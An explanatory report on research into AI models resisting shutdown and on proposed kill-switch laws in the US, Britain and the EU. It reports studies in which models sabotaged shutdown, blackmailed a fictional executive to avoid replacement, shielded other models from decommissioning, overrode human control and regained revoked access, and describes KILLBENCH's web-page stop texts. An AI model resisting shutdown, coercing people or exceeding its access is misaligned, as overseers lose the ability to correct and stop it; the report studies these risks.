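A model can behave like this without fearing shutdown. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or make a press less likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed.

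Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if it is shut down first. With a 90% chance of being shut down, its expected score is 1 point. Reducing that chance to 10% raises the expected score to 9, so the goal of finishing the task is enough to produce resistance to shutdown. Similarly, OpenAI's agents regained access to a service in July in order to pass a test.

Of Thornley's assumptions, the one about tampering matters most in practice. The theorem no longer applies to an agent that has learned to treat tampering as wrong in itself, or to put shutdown above its task. The experiments with wording are in effect attempts to use a sentence to make a model put shutdown above its task.

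### Were the instructions just unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought Palisade's models might simply have been confused about which order came first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, built their own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each condition:

| What the researchers told or asked the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
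|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

They counted a model that looked around before complying as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's, so the 7% is not comparable with Palisade's rates. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

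The model's written reasoning supports their explanation. In 89% of the failures despite the advance warning, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Sometimes the reasoning included a plan to accept the shutdown but wrongly treated taking no action as the way to do so, which is why the clearer instructions also explained how to comply.

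Palisade had also tested clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. According to Live Science, Palisade accepts that ambiguity may play a part but maintains that it "can't be the whole explanation". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test, and it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. It is also a reason not to rely on wording, since both teams were trying to write a clear instruction and only one fully succeeded.

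Readers of their post also objected that the original warning wasn't very ambiguous. One compared it to telling a pupil to take a maths quiz and to let go of the pen if anybody came for it. Few pupils would hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may well assume this is part of the puzzle. The comparison seems fair for an odd laboratory test, but a real shutdown notice may also be an unusual input for a model.

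In an Anthropic experiment, most of the models tested blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Many did so even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. Confusion about priorities can't easily explain that. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this behavior came from a wish for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion that the situation was a test.

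Thorstad finds the Palisade study weak evidence for the larger fear that future systems will resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, because it used a single low-stakes task and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. That criticism is reasonable, but an operator with a misbehaving agent has a narrower concern, whether a stop order can fail. The experiments show that it can, whichever explanation for the resistance is right. A model may continue after a shutdown notice if nobody has told it clearly which instruction takes priority.

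Even if a model complies in all 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Across 10,000 agents, that could mean about 30 that don't stop. This estimate assumes that real orders resemble the test, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda expect that resistance could reappear if somebody changed the setting.

### Tests in 2026

These results all come from 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced. The newer tests are more varied and in some ways less reassuring.

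In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of what they call peer preservation, in which one model protects another from shutdown. *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (Toback, 2026) reports that they tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI agent. Some models defied such orders even though nobody had asked them to protect anything.

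The role of the prompt is again in dispute. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal, and that the team said businesses rarely use such language. But Dawn Song, who worked on the peer preservation study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. If so, that language can't be the only cause, although a model that protects another model may not protect itself.

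Carnegie Mellon University's ROGUE benchmark gives models 82 ordinary computer tasks and checks, in three kinds of situation, whether they let a person take back control. Live in the Future's *CMU Tested 7 Frontier AI Models for Obedience* reports that all seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, overrode human control, and that the models that completed the most tasks overrode it most often. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, and a better model may get further into each task and so have more chances to override someone. Still, if the pattern holds, developers can't expect the problem to fade as models improve.

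Developers are starting to put this priority in writing. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, would require the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't yet have changed how any model acts. A written rule also doesn't show that a model will comply, since some of Palisade's models broke an explicit one. Useful evidence would come from comparing the same models before and after training on the code, using shutdown orders in wording they hadn't seen.

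### KILLBENCH: stop orders that the agent finds on a web page

Hugging Face couldn't switch off the agents that attacked it in July because they were running on somebody else's computers. A website in that position still controls the text that a visiting agent reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025, revised 2026), Lee, Kim and Park tested whether such text can halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

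Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal data and looking for weaknesses in websites. The agents work on copies of websites in a closed test environment. On the second page an agent visits, the researchers place a stop text, and they record whether the agent halts before it takes any harmful action. They tried four kinds of text:

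- a direct command to stop
- a legal warning that cites real computer crime laws
- a string of characters that a computer optimised to trigger refusals
- AutoGuard, a text chosen by automated search to make a model conclude that its task is illegitimate

Some agents refuse the request before they reach the text, so the main measure excludes them. If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and the text halts 30 of the other 60, the halt rate is 50%, not 30%.

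Without any stop text, GPT-5.2 completed 38% of the harmful tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 61%, Grok 4.3 93% and Google's Gemma 4 more than 99%. AutoGuard halted an average of 47% of the agents that read it, compared with 46% for the direct command, 23% for the legal warning and 4% for the optimised string.

The halt rate depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all four texts, it was 46% for GPT-5.2, 26% for Qwen3.6 and 9% for Gemma 4. In the best combination, AutoGuard halted 98% of Grok 4.3 agents that could also see images of the page. The legal warning halted 73% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents but fewer than 1% of agents running a Qwen model altered to remove its refusals. AutoGuard halted 39% of the altered agents. Lee and colleagues think that removing refusals changes how a model responds to its user's requests but not how it responds to text it finds during a task.

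These rates are close to a best case, because the researchers made sure that every agent saw the text. A real agent might never open the page, or its software might cut the text before the model reads it. An operator can also tell the agent in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages. When the researchers did this, AutoGuard's average fell to 16% and the direct command's to 8%. Each figure comes from a single run of the tests, so small differences between the methods mean little.

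The more serious problem is that the texts also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks with each text in place:

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |

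(The halt rates in this table count all harmful runs, including those in which the agent refused at the start.)

The direct command blocked nearly every legitimate agent but stopped only about half of the harmful runs. AutoGuard was more selective but still prevented almost three quarters of the harmless work.

If an agent halts when it reads a stop command in text, anyone who can put text where the agent will read it could halt it. A shop could use this to turn away agents that compare prices, and a stranger might halt agents by posting a comment on someone else's page. Neither would need to steal a key, because nothing in the text shows who wrote it or whether that person has any authority over the agent.

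Better security will probably weaken this kind of stop. Developers are trying to train agents to resist prompt injection, and an agent that ignores a stranger's order to send money would probably also ignore a stranger's order to stop. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments, where fewer harmless agents would encounter it. In the longer run, they want an authenticated channel that websites could use to set binding limits for agents. A well-behaved agent could then tell a genuine order from a forged one, but an operator could still evade the order by using an agent that doesn't check the channel.

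## Who may order a shutdown: bills and laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was based on an export law. In an article that Small Wars Journal summarised, Alan Rozenshtein argues that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Members of Congress have since proposed several standards. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Congress has passed none of these bills. The European Union can already take a model off its market, but that power is not designed for emergencies.

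### Which companies and systems the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge. Its secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the department. A company would fall under the bill if it met three conditions:

- It runs a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
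- It offers the system to others, for instance through an API or a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A covered system is one whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If an hour on one chip costs $2.50, $100 million pays for 20,000 chips running for 83 days. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the threshold. DHS could correct for this when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

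TechTarget expects the revenue test to limit the bill to major AI developers and companies that build large systems on their models. On a strict reading, the test would also exclude new models. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it, so it had earned nothing the year before. The drafters probably meant the combined revenue from all of a company's covered systems, but DHS would need to settle this in its first rules.

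A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Large providers can probably do most of this already; Anthropic, for example, withdrew two models in one evening with no such law in place.

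### What counts as an incident

DHS could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
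- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

Only the second kind requires harm. This lets DHS act before a disaster but makes the other categories very broad. Taken literally, loss of control might include the agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's email, if the model behind it was large enough. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, so a provider with millions of users could send DHS a great many reports about minor failures.

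All four categories exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's July breach began inside a test, with a model the company had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. DHS could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and it applies to systems that a company offers to others. Most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer could use, so on a narrow reading DHS might have been able to stop only the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be strange, because lawmakers cited this incident as evidence that voluntary commitments aren't enough, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

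On the public evidence, the bill would not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either. Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, but nobody had shown that the model was out of its developer's control or had caused serious damage. The bill sets a stricter standard than the export rules in this respect, but it would not repeal them, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

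### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order.

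DHS would have to verify that confirmation through an audit, remote data, an inspection or some other forensic review. This is one of the bill's best provisions, because an official who relied on OpenAI's first report of a complete shutdown in July would have missed the checkpoint that the company found six days later.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| DHS issues its first rules on shutdown capability | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
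| DHS publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The company preserves records, notifies users and confirms the shutdown | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS decides on that request | Five days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
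| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If DHS issued an order at noon on a Monday and the company used its full 48 hours, DHS might not answer until noon the following Monday, and the model would be off in the meantime. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for DHS before applying to the court, which could presumably suspend the order.

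Under the bill, only the company that receives the order can ask for reconsideration or court review, so a hospital that lost a model it relied on would depend on the developer to object. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

### Fines, and an allowance for defects

A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the system for a company that only just met the revenue test. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, each day's fine would equal about three and a half hours of revenue. DHS could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and that may deter the largest developers more than the fines would.

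A company could be fined only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It would also escape liability for a technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but the provision has no exception for emergencies. If a software fault prevented a shutdown while an agent was causing damage, and the company repaired the fault three weeks later, it could argue that it had never violated the law.

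### Forged orders, untested switches and distant copies

The bill has no procedure for authenticating an order. Anthropic had been talking to officials for hours before the June directive arrived, but an overnight order from an unfamiliar official would be harder to verify. Someone impersonating DHS could cut off millions of people's access to a model without stealing any of the developer's keys.

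A company that fears the fines might comply with an order before checking that it is genuine, although "as soon as practicable" surely leaves time for a phone call. DHS and the developers could agree in advance on which officials may give orders and which numbers to call back, and could require digital signatures from two officials. A ten-minute check would have made little difference in June, when the shutdown took hours, but it would matter more against agents as fast as those in July. In that case, the company could pause the suspicious agents on its own authority while it checked an order to withdraw the whole model.

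The bill also does not require regular tests. Companies would have to "maintain" the ability to shut a system down, but DHS would have to verify a shutdown only after an order. The first full trial of a company's switch could therefore be a real emergency. A drill is the obvious way to find delays like the one Google had with its emergency switch in 2025, and DHS could add drills to its rules or to the voluntary standards. With no required test and a 30-day allowance for defects, companies would have rather little legal reason to look for faults.

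Copies on other companies' machines are a larger problem, because an order binds only the company that receives it. AWS cut off a model at its developer's request in June, but the bill doesn't require cloud providers to obey such requests. A provider that earns enough from the model may itself be a covered company, and DHS could then send it a second order. A smaller reseller might fall below the revenue threshold, though it would still lose the model if it depended on the developer's servers.

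The bill offers very little for open-weight models. DHS must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but no rule could let a developer switch off copies that other people have already downloaded. Lieu told CNBC that Congress should act this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), which is a fair reason to start with the models that companies can turn off.

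Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a different doubt, that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. Under the bill, interference with a shutdown is grounds for an emergency order. But the order would go to the company whose shutdown instruction had failed, so it would help only if the company had another way to stop the model, such as cutting the power.

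### The bill's prospects and its rivals

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and he would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, according to Broadband Breakfast.

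The main rival proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision to companies. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. He said developers, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The act appears to be Senate bill 5417, one of the proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues list.

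On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. The Senate has not voted on the bill itself.

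Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title on September 24. According to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. His bill is presumably a companion to Kennedy's. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes a fourth bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Such standards could supply some of the tests that Lieu's bill lacks.

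Few members of Congress expected quick action when the Associated Press asked them in September. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

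### California's two attempts

California tried first with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to report on their safety testing and build in a way to shut down their models. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) described these requirements while the bill was before the legislature. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate for a kill switch that governments could use.

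SB 1047 was clearer than Lieu's bill about copies. Its final version defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and all versions derived from it, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers would not have had to recall downloaded weights, which is impossible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

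On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", according to the state's announcement. That wording suggests preparatory work rather than a power officials can already use. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so a binding duty on developers would probably need a new law.

Congress may limit what California can do next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but the revised text has not been released. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu accepts federal rules that displace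 weaker state laws but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

### Britain: a power over data centres

British MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations giving a minister last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, during an AI emergency. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial technology industry, reported that the government had not endorsed the amendment and the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

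Such an order could work well against a model that runs in one British data centre. But many commercial services are built to survive the loss of a site. Their software moves traffic to another region and restarts programs there, so the service might only slow down. Queued tasks could still run, and an agent might have started jobs on other companies' systems. The shutdown could also interrupt unrelated customers' systems in the same building, including those used for trading and settlement. Officials could avoid this by ordering the operator to stop only the dangerous workload, but the operator would need an accurate record of what runs where.

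In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The headline quotes the objection that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". The reasoning seems to be that a domestic switch can't stop models that run abroad.

This is true, and it's a good argument against relying on such a power, but a weaker one against having it. Britain could still need to stop a stolen model or a runaway agent on British servers, and no American official could order a British data centre to do so. Whether those cases justify the risk to other customers depends mostly on how precisely operators can isolate a workload.

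### The EU's stop button and its power over models

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. The organisation using the system assigns those people, and the article does not give officials a way to stop the system themselves.

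Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT. The European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission does so, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider and may accept binding commitments instead.

| Provision | Who can use it | In force in December 2026? |
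|---|---|---|
| Stop function for high-risk systems | Staff of the organisation using the system | Apparently not yet |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | – | Yes, since August 2, 2025, with extra time for older models |
| Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The European Commission | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |

The stop function was due to become compulsory on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone the high-risk rules. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

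A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the top fine in Lieu's bill. The EU's power is also wider in that the Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident. But evaluations and dialogue take time, and the power concerns the European market, so a provider could comply by withdrawing a model from Europe while keeping it running everywhere else. This would protect Europeans from a product with poor safeguards, but not from an agent attacking them from a server outside Europe.

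### Who should hold the trigger

Kennedy would let companies decide when to use the switch, and Lieu would let DHS overrule them. The best argument for Lieu's approach is Vermeer's point to Hall that companies have little incentive to use a switch. They bear the cost of stopping a product, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on people outside the company. The summer's events fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June, and Anthropic withdrew Fable only after a legal order.

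DW, the German broadcaster, objects that the AI Kill Switch Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. These companies would operate the switch and report incidents, so the government could easily learn of a problem too late. Even if OpenAI's first alert, on June 27, had counted as a covered incident, the company could lawfully have waited until July 12 to report it, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

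So when an emergency unfolds in hours, the company has to order the shutdown itself. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule would do more in such a case than any federal order. A government's power to order a shutdown is more useful when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act, or when a risky model stays on sale for weeks. Lieu's bill would be stronger if it also required companies to have a rule like OpenAI's.

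Officials who act quickly act on incomplete evidence, so some orders will be wrong. How certain an official needs to be depends partly on how soon someone can correct a mistake. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $50 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model running would cause $10 billion in damage. A mistaken order that lasts seven days costs $350 million, so on these invented figures the order is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 3.5%. If an independent reviewer could lift a mistaken order within a day, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. Faster review would therefore make early orders easier to justify, so supporters of the bill have a reason to want it too.

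Officials could also abuse the power to punish a company that had criticised the government or to cut off a user they disliked. Lieu's bill partly guards against this by requiring DHS to find that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress, and by allowing a court to review the order. But the bill defines loss of control broadly, and DHS would judge requests to reconsider its own orders. The bill also sets no deadline for the report to Congress and exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might struggle to tell a justified order from a political one. A short independent technical review, with a public summary, would help with both error and abuse.

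The strongest objection to any broad shutdown is the harm to people who depend on the model. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, takes this fear furthest, claiming in its title that a kill switch would cause doomsday. That is an exaggeration for today's chatbots, but the danger grows as companies build models into essential services. Rand Paul's example of prescription software illustrates this well. A hospital's own program might be far too small for Lieu's bill to cover, yet it would stop working if it relied on a large model that DHS had ordered offline.

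Supporters can point out that the bill requires DHS, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way of moving customers to a backup. One endorsement of the bill, published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in higher-stakes markets. Another says that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a common-sense way to keep humans in control. Some of the industry seems open to the idea as well. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, floated mandatory kill switches in September.

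No evidence yet supports the prediction of faster deployment, but the point about backups is sound and doesn't depend on the bill. TechTarget advises companies to consider shutdown terms in their contracts with AI vendors now. For a hospital, the most useful term would probably require a tested substitute model on a different provider's servers, since a single order could shut down everything the first provider hosts.
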